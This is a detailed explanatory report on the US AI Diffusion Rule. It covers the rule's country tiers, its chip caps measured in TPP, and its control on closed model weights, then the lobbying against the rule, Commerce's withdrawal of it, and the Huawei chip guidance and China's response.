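# The withdrawal of the US AI Diffusion Rule, from May 2025 to its formal repeal in November 2026

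## What the January 2025 rule required

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that set worldwide licensing terms for advanced AI chips and for the weights of the most powerful closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. Companies never had to comply with most of it. On 13 May, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it. The announcement left the text in the regulations. BIS said it would formalize the rescission later with a notice in the Federal Register, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues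 Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

### Chip controls before 2025

The rule amended the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine which commercial and dual-use goods, software and technology need a license to be exported from the United States or re-exported from one foreign country to another. Controls on AI chips began in October 2022, when BIS started requiring a license to send certain advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China. BIS said it was concerned that Chinese military and intelligence services would use the chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor citizens.

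Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by making versions for China that fell just below the performance thresholds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2023 BIS changed the thresholds to cover those chips. It also extended the license requirement to more countries, and to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operated. A year later it created a faster channel for exports to foreign data centers it had vetted, and in December 2024 it added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on.

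Earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from particular countries, while the AI Diffusion Rule dealt with large numbers of chips going everywhere else. BIS cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries that didn't require a license. This is usually called diversion, which means that legally exported chips end up with a buyer or in a country barred from receiving them.

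### Aims and dates

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), begins with the reasons for the rule. Citing US intelligence and homeland security assessments from 2024, BIS expected advanced models to support military and intelligence work, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, power offensive cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. It gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that could provide a layperson with protocols and troubleshooting advice for making a weapon.

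BIS weighed this against the gains from spreading the technology, in medicine, education, food supply and other areas. Foreign companies might find uses that American ones would miss. US developers also needed large data centers abroad, partly to serve foreign customers well, so a ban on exports would have hurt the lead that BIS wanted to protect. BIS chose to let the technology spread in stages, so that officials would have time to understand each generation of models before the weights and the largest chip clusters left the US and its close allies. The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, through an app or a programming interface.

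The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the document as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect while the agency still collects public comments. It took effect on 13 January 2025, and the Federal Register published it on 15 January. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and comments were due the same day. They had until 15 January 2026 to meet three sets of security provisions, which covered the protection of chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity and the vetting of staff. But they could use the new license exceptions and authorizations immediately, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

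### The license requirement and how BIS measured chips

The rule's basic requirement was a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, including US allies. It also covered chips made abroad with US technology or software, so a chip from a Taiwanese factory could need a license. BIS then added exceptions and approval routes, which account for most of the rule's length and complexity.

Nearly every limit uses a unit called total processing performance (TPP). The formula is

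TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The 2 is there because the industry counts one multiply-and-add as two operations. If a chip gives different results at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is also the main threshold for control. (Chips from 1,600 upward could qualify too, if they packed enough performance into each square millimeter.) Nvidia's H100, a standard data center chip of the period, performs about 990 trillion such operations and has a TPP of about 15,800.

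A separate exception covered chips exported to most countries if they were not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming computers. To avoid disrupting the supply chain, BIS made another exception for the same countries, covering chips that private companies needed to develop, manufacture or warehouse AI hardware, provided nobody used them to train models.

### Three groups of countries

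The rule sorted countries into groups that people soon called Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, though the legal text does not use those names.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 other places: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose them because their governments had measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. A buyer there could receive chips without a license or a cap, but had to certify once that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside Tier 1, or rent such companies enough computing power to train a model that the rule controlled. If a buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send that certificate to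 BIS.

A buyer could use the exception only if it and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in Tier 1, so the German subsidiary of an Indian group did not qualify.

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and North Korea. The rule changed nothing for them, and BIS continued to review license applications with a presumption of denial.

Everyone else was in Tier 2. That meant most of the world, including India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and 19 of NATO's 32 members. Here the rule offered several ways to buy:

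- **Small orders.** Each recipient could take up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license. The conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply it by ordering through subsidiaries. The seller had to ship directly to the recipient, obtain a certificate that the order stayed within the yearly limit, and send BIS a copy within 30 days.
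- **Individual licenses.** BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed to a country reached 790 million TPP, a single total for the years 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could have its allocation raised by up to 100%.
- **Validated end users.** A data center operator could apply for advance approval and then receive chips without a license for each shipment. Those chips did not count against the country's allocation.

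An applicant for an individual license had to attach a purchase order, and the license would normally last one year instead of the usual four. Both provisions made it harder to reserve part of a country's allocation without a real sale.

### Universal and national validated end users

Validated status came in two forms, and a company's home country determined which it could seek.

Companies based in Tier 1 could apply for universal status. One approval let them build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3, and BIS would decide on complete applications within 30 days, as appropriate. A company with this status could have no more than 25% of its computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1. Its total included the computing power of all its parents and subsidiaries. A company with headquarters in the US also had to keep at least half its total there.

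National status was also open to companies from Tier 2. It covered one country at a time, and several companies could hold it in the same country, each with its own allocation. The rule fixed each company's allocation per country at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, rising to 1.58 billion by the end of that year, 4.27 billion by the end of 2026, and a final level of 5.06 billion in 2027. BIS based these figures on its forecast of the clusters needed for the most advanced models, and set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind that forecast.

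The text is slightly inconsistent about what a company's government had to do. In one passage, the US "may" seek assurances from the host government before approval, but the list of conditions requires an arrangement between the two governments.

The security conditions required operators to meet the standards behind FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security baseline for civilian cloud services, and to have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. The core server areas could have no windows. Each site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet staff, bar former employees of Tier 3 governments from unescorted access, and run a program against insider threats. They could have no ties to Tier 3 militaries, and had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking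 equipment from Tier 3 companies, which in practice meant Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

Approved companies also had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, site by site. An applicant for national status had to explain how it could prove its chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, since the signals would take too long if a chip had been moved to another continent.

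### What one operator could buy

An H100 chip has a TPP of 15,800, so the limit of 26.9 million TPP equals about 1,700 H100s, and the national cap of 790 million TPP equals 50,000. Sam Winter-Levy's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), published the day the rule was released, also puts the national cap at roughly 50,000 advanced chips.

Take a data center company based in Poland, a Tier 2 country, with no Chinese owners or partners. Its choices would have been these:

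| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million a year | About 1,700 a year |
| Individual license | A share of Poland's 790 million through 2027 | A share of about 50,000 |
| Individual license, after Polish government assurances | A share of up to 1.58 billion | A share of up to about 100,000 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | About 40,000 |
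| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | About 100,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | About 320,000 |

A company that used only the small-order exception could have bought about 5,100 H100s over three years, plenty for a university or an ordinary business. If it sought individual licenses, it would have competed with every other unvalidated buyer in Poland for the same 50,000. By 2027, one company with national status could have held over six times as many chips as the whole country could obtain through ordinary licenses. All these counts would fall as chips improved, because the caps were set in TPP, and a chip rated at twice the H100 would halve them.

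An American cloud company with universal status that owned the equivalent of one million H100s worldwide could also have placed up to 70,000 of them in Poland, and up to 250,000 in all Tier 2 countries together. It would have needed about 4.6 million worldwide to match the 320,000 that the Polish company could reach in 2027. The percentage limits were therefore not obviously more generous than the national allocations. Their advantage was convenience, since one approval covered most of the world.

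### The control on closed model weights

The rule also added an entry, numbered 4E091, to the US list of controlled items for the weights of advanced AI models. This was the more novel half of the rule because weights are a file, which a thief can copy in moments and send anywhere. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards. BIS considered the harm from even one leak extreme and close to irreversible.

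The entry covered closed models, whose weights the developer has not published, that were trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. BIS used training computation as a proxy for capability because evidence suggested that the two tend to rise together, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It chose 10²⁶ because the weights of models below this threshold were already stored on servers around the world and foreign developers could supply similar ones. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities much easier. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no model met the threshold in January 2025.

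License applications for companies from outside Tier 1 faced a presumption of denial. Companies from Tier 1 could hold controlled weights without a license anywhere except Tier 3, if any facility outside Tier 1 met the three sets of security provisions due in January 2026. An American developer could thus have run its best model from a secure data center in Warsaw or Mumbai, while a Polish or Indian company could not have received the weights. The control also applied to weights that foreign developers produced on chips subject to US controls. The rule warned cloud providers that if the US subsidiary of a company from outside Tier 1 rented American computers to train a model covered by the control, they should ask whether the weights would then leave the country.

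The chip caps could keep Tier 2 countries behind a moving frontier, but they could not entirely prevent training there above the weight control's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If chips in a training run achieve 40% of their rated speed, a cluster of 1,700 H100s would need almost five years to reach that threshold, which supports BIS's view that small orders posed little risk. A cluster of 50,000 would need about two months, so a single operator that obtained the full national allocation could have trained a model above the threshold. BIS partly addressed this gap with a separate condition that barred validated end users from training a 4E091 model outside Tier 1 without its permission.

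The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. BIS explained that it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that it judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones. It also said that publication helped small research groups, including those that study AI safety, and small companies with specialist products such as translation tools, and that it let governments and independent researchers examine a model's risks. BIS concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks "for now", leaving open the possibility of reconsidering the exemption. A published model stayed exempt after users retrained it if the extra training was within 25% of the total or 2 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher.

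The exemption also tied the threshold for closed models to the best open model. If that model had reached a capability that normally took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the rule would no longer have controlled closed models trained with less, because there would be little reason to steal one when an equally good model was free. This kept the rule from penalizing closed developers, but it also meant that the control would cover only closed models more capable than the best open one.

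### The strategic case for the design

Winter-Levy read the rule as an attempt to reconcile two US goals. The first was to sell American AI widely, which would earn money and draw countries away from Chinese technology. The second was to keep the machines that produce AI in the US and closely allied countries, which would matter if AI became the central strategic technology of the coming years.

The rule's validated end user program was modeled on a deal with G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates. After the 2023 controls, the UAE needed US licenses for advanced chips, and G42 got access to Nvidia hardware only after it sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and partnered with Microsoft. US officials liked the result but not the months of negotiation over a single company. The program published terms under which other companies could get similar access.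 Approved companies were exempt from the national cap, which gave them a strong reason to accept US security standards. Large US cloud companies would control access to the chips in countries where the US government did not yet trust local operators.

The strategy depended on buyers having no other source of advanced AI chips. Nvidia, Oracle and others argued that Tier 2 countries would turn to China. The Biden administration replied that it had no evidence China could export AI chips in large numbers. As far as anyone could tell, Huawei had built no data centers with its own advanced AI chips outside China, and Chinese companies were stockpiling and smuggling Western ones. The administration's view was reasonable given the evidence in January 2025, but the strategy would work only while China's supply remained limited. The Carnegie Endowment analysis accepts that US leverage might erode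 once China could make advanced chips at scale.

Winter-Levy thought much of the concept was sound but was less sure of the execution. The rule was long and full of compromises from a contentious interagency process. In his view, it would need competent administration to avoid licensing delays, and it made sense only if the US also reformed its permitting and energy policy so that the data centers kept out of Tier 2 could be built there instead. He also thought the practical effect might be smaller than the text suggested, because most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States and only a few Tier 2 countries had the means and ambition to build enough for the caps to matter.

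## Who opposed the rule, and why Commerce withdrew it

Opposition to the AI Diffusion Rule began before BIS published it. A draft leaked, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against it without success, as Fortune (2025) reported. Over the next four months European governments, Switzerland and Republican lawmakers joined them. Many opponents argued that the caps would send buyers to Chinese suppliers, but they wanted different remedies. Oracle wanted BIS to start again, Microsoft wanted to keep the security conditions, and Poland mainly wanted to be in Tier 1.

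### What the companies asked for

In January 2025 Ned Finkle, a vice president of Nvidia, called the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret. He wrote that it would do nothing for US security and would control technology already in gaming computers. The second claim was overstated, since BIS had made an exception for gaming chips in most countries. Finkle proposed no amendments and looked forward to a return to the policies of the first Trump administration.

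Nvidia earned more abroad than in the United States, with about 17% of its revenue coming from China. Earlier controls already kept its best chips out of China, so the new caps threatened markets that were still open. By spring its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was asking for "significant changes". According to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, he told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that without these changes American chip companies would have to retreat from the rest of the world as they had from China. This was an exaggeration, because the rule set no national caps for Tier 1 countries.

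Oracle, which rents out computing power, fought the rule hardest. In December 2024, its executive vice president Ken Glueck ranked the proposal below the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in key for the government, in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024). His main objection, in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), was that BIS would be regulating nearly all commercial cloud computing for the first time. He wrote that most AI chips in the cloud run ordinary services such as fraud detection, and that the cloud company owns them and knows where they are. He wanted BIS to control only dangerous uses and the very large clusters that can train the most advanced models.

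Glueck also claimed that the draft would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80%, but he showed no calculation. The figure is hard to reconcile with estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that over 75% of AI data center capacity was already in Tier 1 countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites these estimates.

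In February, Glueck (2025) argued in *America Last* that the rule's percentage limits would leave most countries with no chips from approved American operators. A company with universal status would have been allowed 7% in any one Tier 2 country and 25% across all of them, so using the full 7% in three countries would have left it 4 percentage points for the rest. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle could each choose different countries, so Glueck's conclusion doesn't follow.

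He argued more convincingly that the percentages let a company send more chips to Saudi Arabia if it installed more in the US, although the risk of diversion depends on the number of chips in Saudi Arabia. The percentages helped keep most construction in the US, which was another aim of the rule, but they were a poor measure of the danger in any one country.

Glueck asked Commerce to withdraw the rule and begin with a notice of proposed rulemaking, which would let companies comment before anything took effect. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS expected this to exceed the 7% limit.

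Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, opposed only parts of the rule in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published on 27 February. He wanted to keep the security standards for data centers and give Commerce the resources to approve applications quickly and catch diversion, but he asked the administration to remove the caps and stop placing friendly countries in Tier 2. He wrote that customers in those countries could no longer be confident that Microsoft would have enough computing capacity to sell them. The company planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, over half of it in the US, and had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland.

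These requests suited Microsoft. Large cloud companies could meet strict security standards more easily than new competitors, and Harithas expected that data center owners in Tier 2 who couldn't wait for approval would lease their space to the large companies. SemiAnalysis included the phrase "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears" in the title of its study of the rule. Still, Smith's argument about the design had merit, because guards, audits and staff vetting address diversion more directly than a national quota does.

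### Objections from governments

The rule put 10 European Union members in Tier 1 and 17 in Tier 2, including Poland, Portugal, Greece, Austria and the Baltic states. A Polish company building a data center in Germany, a Tier 1 country, would still have been a Tier 2 buyer. The EU's technology and trade commissioners called the bloc an economic opportunity for the US, "not a security risk", in their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. Members of the European Parliament complained that the tiers divided the single market, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

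Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the decision "incomprehensible" and said Washington did not understand that it had a loyal ally. His ministry said nobody had consulted it, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). Deputy minister Dariusz Standerski said Poland used less than 10% of its new limit and that the problem was long-term, Notes from Poland (2025) reported. In a later news agency story carried by Froggyweb, he said the Biden administration could not give a specific reason for putting Poland in Tier 2, and he saw a "big chance" that Poland would move to Tier 1 under Trump.

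According to Glueck, Poland and Switzerland were in the top group in the leaked draft but lost their places before publication. Harithas suspected that Washington doubted some allies' ability to enforce export controls.

Swiss economics minister Guy Parmelin publicly asked whether the rule was meant to protect security or to slow Swiss development, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. CH++, a Swiss science policy group, calculated that the national cap would cover about 16,500 of the latest chips through 2027. The usual figure of 50,000 counts older H100s. CH++ thought Switzerland's 20 largest companies could easily use 60% of the allocation. In April the Swiss government confirmed that it had hired the law firm Akin Gump to lobby for full access, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*.

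India had about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity planned, and the conglomerate Reliance wanted to build a campus of that size on its own. An April study of US-Indian technology cooperation by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that the 7% limit could hold back American cloud companies' investments in India. The study agreed with the reasons for the rule but recommended revising the caps. Abhishek Singh, a senior IT ministry official, told Grover about India's talks with Washington (*In talks with the US for easing of AI chip curbs*). The immediate threat was limited in India too. According to the Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, Indian companies could still have obtained all the chips they needed, but future capital and talent might have gone elsewhere.

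Harithas expected Malaysia to lose the most. SemiAnalysis projected that the country's data center capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. But the government was calm in public. Deputy trade minister Liew Chin Tong said existing data centers would be safe and promised to wait and see, according to Bernama's *US AI Chip Export Restrictions Will Not Impact Malaysia’s Existing Data Centres* (2025). A month later he told parliament that Malaysia might face challenges in developing AI data centers, as reported in The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not disrupt data centres* (2025).

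Malaysia also illustrated why BIS wanted limits. Chinese companies could gain the use of chips they could not import, either by leasing data center capacity, which is legal, or through illegal smuggling. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. In March, Malaysia's trade minister said the US had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025).

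Much of the public case for the Gulf states came from Microsoft. AGBI's *Microsoft urges rule change on US exports of AI chips to Gulf* (2025) reported its appeal on behalf of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. But the rule might have helped both countries, because companies in parts of the Middle East already needed a license for any advanced chip and the rule offered them ways to buy without one. Harithas thought the UAE would welcome the clarity. Tier 2 status was a new restriction for Poland or Malaysia but possibly meant easier access for the UAE.

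### Republican lawmakers

In April seven Republican senators, led by Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before 15 May, according to the Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). They objected to Israel's place in Tier 2 and to rules they said would be hard for companies to follow and for the government to enforce. They expected Tier 2 buyers to choose "unregulated, cheap substitutes" from China or develop their own technology outside US controls.

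Representatives Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin wrote to Lutnick on 30 April that they would accept either withdrawal of the rule or fundamental changes to it (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025). They feared a repeat of 5G mobile networks, where they thought America had lost its lead, and argued that foreign sales pay for the next generation of American chips. They also wrote that the rule limited sales "regardless of cluster size", overlooking its exception for small orders.

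### Would buyers have turned to China?

Most of them probably could not have done so over the following year or two. Harithas opposed much of the rule's design, but he rejected the idea that Huawei could soon replace Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip performed 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. SemiAnalysis expected China to make 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would install 14.3 million AI chips in the US alone. Even if all the Chinese chips had been the newer 910C, rated at 780 trillion operations per second, their combined computing power would have equaled that of only about 620,000 of those Blackwell chips.

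Glueck answered that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. That works for a buyer who can find enough chips and electricity, but Huawei also had a large market at home. Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s, a less powerful chip Nvidia made for China, before the Trump administration restricted the chip in April 2025. With those orders blocked, Huawei had even less reason to send chips abroad. Huang told Congress that Huawei was rapidly expanding its efforts to build AI data centers in other countries, but Nolan's account of the meeting gives no figures.

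Harithas made a different and more persuasive argument about the longer term. He expected Tier 2 governments to accept the rule in public and buy every American chip they could. But they would now know that Washington meant to keep them a generation behind and could tighten the limits again. Richer countries would gradually invest in less advanced chips of their own, perhaps for specific industrial tasks, and pool their computing power. They would also build on free Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which they could use without American approval. He called this a "Third Way", in which countries would move away from US technology without siding with China.

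He acknowledged that this would take years. Chips based on RISC-V, an open design that any country can use, were still at an early stage for AI. He thought the rule would hold as long as compliance cost less than switching, alternative chips stayed inefficient and China progressed slowly. The argument is plausible but hard to test. Malaysia's mild public statements, for example, are equally consistent with the private resentment he predicted and with a government that was not very worried.

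His remedy was also much milder than withdrawal. He proposed a "Tier 2A" with higher caps, which officials could revise every year, for countries with large data center plans and stricter enforcement.

### The case for keeping the rule

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked the administration to keep the rule and strengthen it. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, dated 29 April 2025, predicted that AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The company wanted the US to control where the necessary chips went before then. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, likewise considered computing power the most promising way to influence who gains from AI.

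Anthropic's figures on Huawei support Harithas's view of the near term. Only about 20% of Ascend 910B chips came off the production line without defects, a share that had not improved in five years. Huawei raised performance per watt by 14% between the original Ascend 910 of 2019 and the 910C, while Nvidia raised its own by 167% between 2020 and 2024. Anthropic conceded that Huawei could match Nvidia's complete systems by combining more chips, though this would use more electricity.

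Anthropic and Glueck drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek, whose R1 model had surprised the industry in January. Glueck took it as proof that weaker chips could produce a competitive model. Anthropic pointed out that DeepSeek had bought 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls, and that DeepSeek's founder called the chip embargo the company's main constraint. Anthropic also cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that since late 2021 American labs had increased their training computation fivefold each year and Chinese labs only threefold. But the US did not restrict these chips until October 2022, so the controls cannot explain the start of the Chinese labs' slower growth.

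Anthropic's other main argument was that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for a full build-out both in the US and abroad, so every large foreign data center would displace an American one. It feared that without the caps, AI infrastructure would move overseas, as solar panel and battery production had. The argument also served Anthropic's interests, since American labs were short of chips and limits on foreign buyers might leave more for them.

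Anthropic wanted three changes:

- Tier 2 countries with good security could obtain more chips by signing agreements with Washington against smuggling.
- BIS would lower the small-order limit of 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, because smugglers could place repeated orders just below it.
- BIS would receive more money for enforcement.

It also asked the administration to leave the rule in force during any revision, since a pause would give Chinese companies time to stockpile.

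The next day Anthropic published a summary, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), which mentioned smugglers who hid processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed chips with live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" and accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators.

Both incidents had happened. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia denies chip smuggling claims involving fake pregnancies*, a woman had carried 202 Intel processors into China under a false belly, and Hong Kong customs had found 70 display cards in a shipment of lobsters. Neither case involved the heavy AI servers that Nvidia had in mind. Anthropic also cited 53,000 chips sent to China through South Korea, but they were worth only $12 million, or about $230 each, far too little for data center AI chips. Its best evidence was a $390 million case in Singapore. Anthropic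 said prosecutors there alleged that local firms had arranged to send Nvidia servers to DeepSeek. Nvidia's reply, as Nolan reported it, did not address that case.

### The withdrawal

In early 2025 it was unclear whether the administration would side with the critics. Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* noted reports in February that officials were considering tougher controls, and Harithas thought Trump would probably keep and expand the rule.

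On 7 May a Commerce spokesperson called the AI Diffusion Rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said the department would replace it with a much simpler one. Ricketts welcomed the news the same day and offered to work on the new rule (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025). On 13 May Commerce announced the rescission in a press release, along with three guidance documents on related controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told its officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a replacement "in the future" but gave no date.

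Commerce gave three reasons for withdrawing the rule. One was that its requirements would have stifled American innovation, as Nvidia had argued in January. McCormick and Franklin had said this would happen because lost foreign sales would mean less money for research. Commerce published no estimate of the loss. As long as customers wanted more AI chips than the industry could make, Nvidia could have sold many of the chips blocked by the caps to buyers in the US or Tier 1 countries, so the immediate effect might have been small. The danger to innovation would have been greater if supply had caught up with demand while the caps were in place.

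Commerce also said the rule would have imposed burdensome requirements on companies. This was Oracle's main complaint, and the best supported of Commerce's three reasons. CSIS counted 19 certification and policy requirements for universal status alone. Microsoft also wanted a simpler rule, but it had asked the administration to keep the security standards, which accounted for much of the compliance work.

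Commerce's third reason was that the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Poland, Switzerland and the European Commission had protested about this, and Smith had made it the main point of Microsoft's appeal. It was a strong reason to change the list of countries, but Commerce could have answered Poland's and Switzerland's complaints by moving both countries into Tier 1 and keeping the rest of the rule.

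Commerce did not dispute the security risks BIS had based the rule on in January. Kessler said the administration would share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. None of Commerce's three reasons dealt specifically with the control on model weights. Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft had also left it out of their public objections. Anthropic, which developed the kind of closed model the control was meant to cover, had supported restrictions on certain weights.

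Commerce neither offered an alternative before 15 May, which the senators had requested, nor kept the old rule in force until a new one was ready, which Anthropic had requested.

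## Huawei guidance, Gulf chip deals and reactions to the withdrawal

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 remained in force after the withdrawal. The law firm Baker McKenzie explained that sellers still needed a license to ship to China, Russia and several other groups of countries. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were in one of these groups. Sellers also needed a license to supply any company, anywhere, with a parent in China. Other buyers in Poland and Malaysia could again buy chips without a license.

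On the day it announced the rescission, BIS published three guidance documents, on Huawei's chips, on American chips used to train Chinese AI models, and on signs of diversion. The documents told companies how BIS interpreted existing rules and what checks it expected, but Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out that they were not regulations.

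### General Prohibition 10 and Huawei's chips

General Prohibition 10 is a provision of the EAR that works rather like a law against handling stolen goods. Nobody may buy, sell, use, store, finance or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has broken the regulations in connection with it, or is about to. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS applied this to advanced chips from Chinese companies and named three of them, Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The reasoning has four steps:

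1. **US jurisdiction.** The EAR cover some foreign-made goods if US technology helped to produce them. BIS considered it likely that Chinese companies had designed these chips with American software, or that factories had made them on equipment derived from American technology, or both.
2. **A missing license.** The designer would have needed a BIS license to send its design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. Certain companies on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, could not take part without a license either. BIS saw a "high probability" that a license had been necessary. If nobody had obtained one, someone had probably broken the rules.
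3. **Knowledge.** Under the EAR, a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it. Once BIS had published its view, a buyer could hardly plead ignorance. Morrison Foerster described this as BIS conferring its own knowledge on the industry.
4. **Use.** The prohibition includes use and applies to people outside the United States. A company running Ascend servers in Kuala Lumpur could therefore commit an offense without having had any part in making the chips.

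BIS warned of fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. Buyers could protect themselves by confirming that their suppliers held the necessary licenses, and BIS promised not to pursue anyone who obtained a chip only to test it.

The law firm Hughes Hubbard called this the first warning of its kind based on a presumption of "high probability". The presumption is plausible because chip production depends heavily on American tools, but BIS gave only general reasons and no evidence about the history of any particular chip. A data center that needed Nvidia's chips had much more to lose if BIS cut off its access to American goods than a Chinese company already on the Entity List.

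### The revised press release and China's response

BIS announced in its first press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). BIS replaced this sentence within days. The current version of its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes guidance "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips. The law firm Akin noted the new version on 16 May.

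The first press release went beyond a presumption and stated that every user was breaking the law. The formal guidance had used the word "risks" from the start, according to The Star's *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips* (2025), so the correction brought the release into line with the guidance and did not change companies' legal position.

China's commerce ministry objected to both versions. At a press conference on 15 May, a spokeswoman for MOFCOM (2025) called the announcement "unilateral coercion" and promised firm measures to protect Chinese companies. Only days earlier, at talks in Geneva, the US had agreed to cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and China to cut its own to 10%, as Fortune (2025) reported. On 19 May the ministry accused the US of undermining the Geneva agreement. It acknowledged the new wording but said the substance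 had not changed, according to CGTN's *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025). It also complained that the US was trying to control how Chinese companies used Chinese chips inside China. The complaint was accurate, since BIS had made no exception for use in China.

Two days later the ministry went further, warning that anyone who carried out the US measures, or helped to, risked breaking Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). That law gives Beijing wide discretion to punish companies for obeying foreign restrictions on China. A multinational with a Chinese subsidiary now risked a US penalty if the subsidiary used Ascend chips and a Chinese penalty if it refused to use them because of the US guidance.

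The law firm Akin thought Washington might also be using the guidance to "exert leverage" in negotiations over American chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025). If Huawei's chips carried a legal risk, other governments would have more reason to accept US security terms in return for Nvidia chips.

### American chips and Chinese AI models

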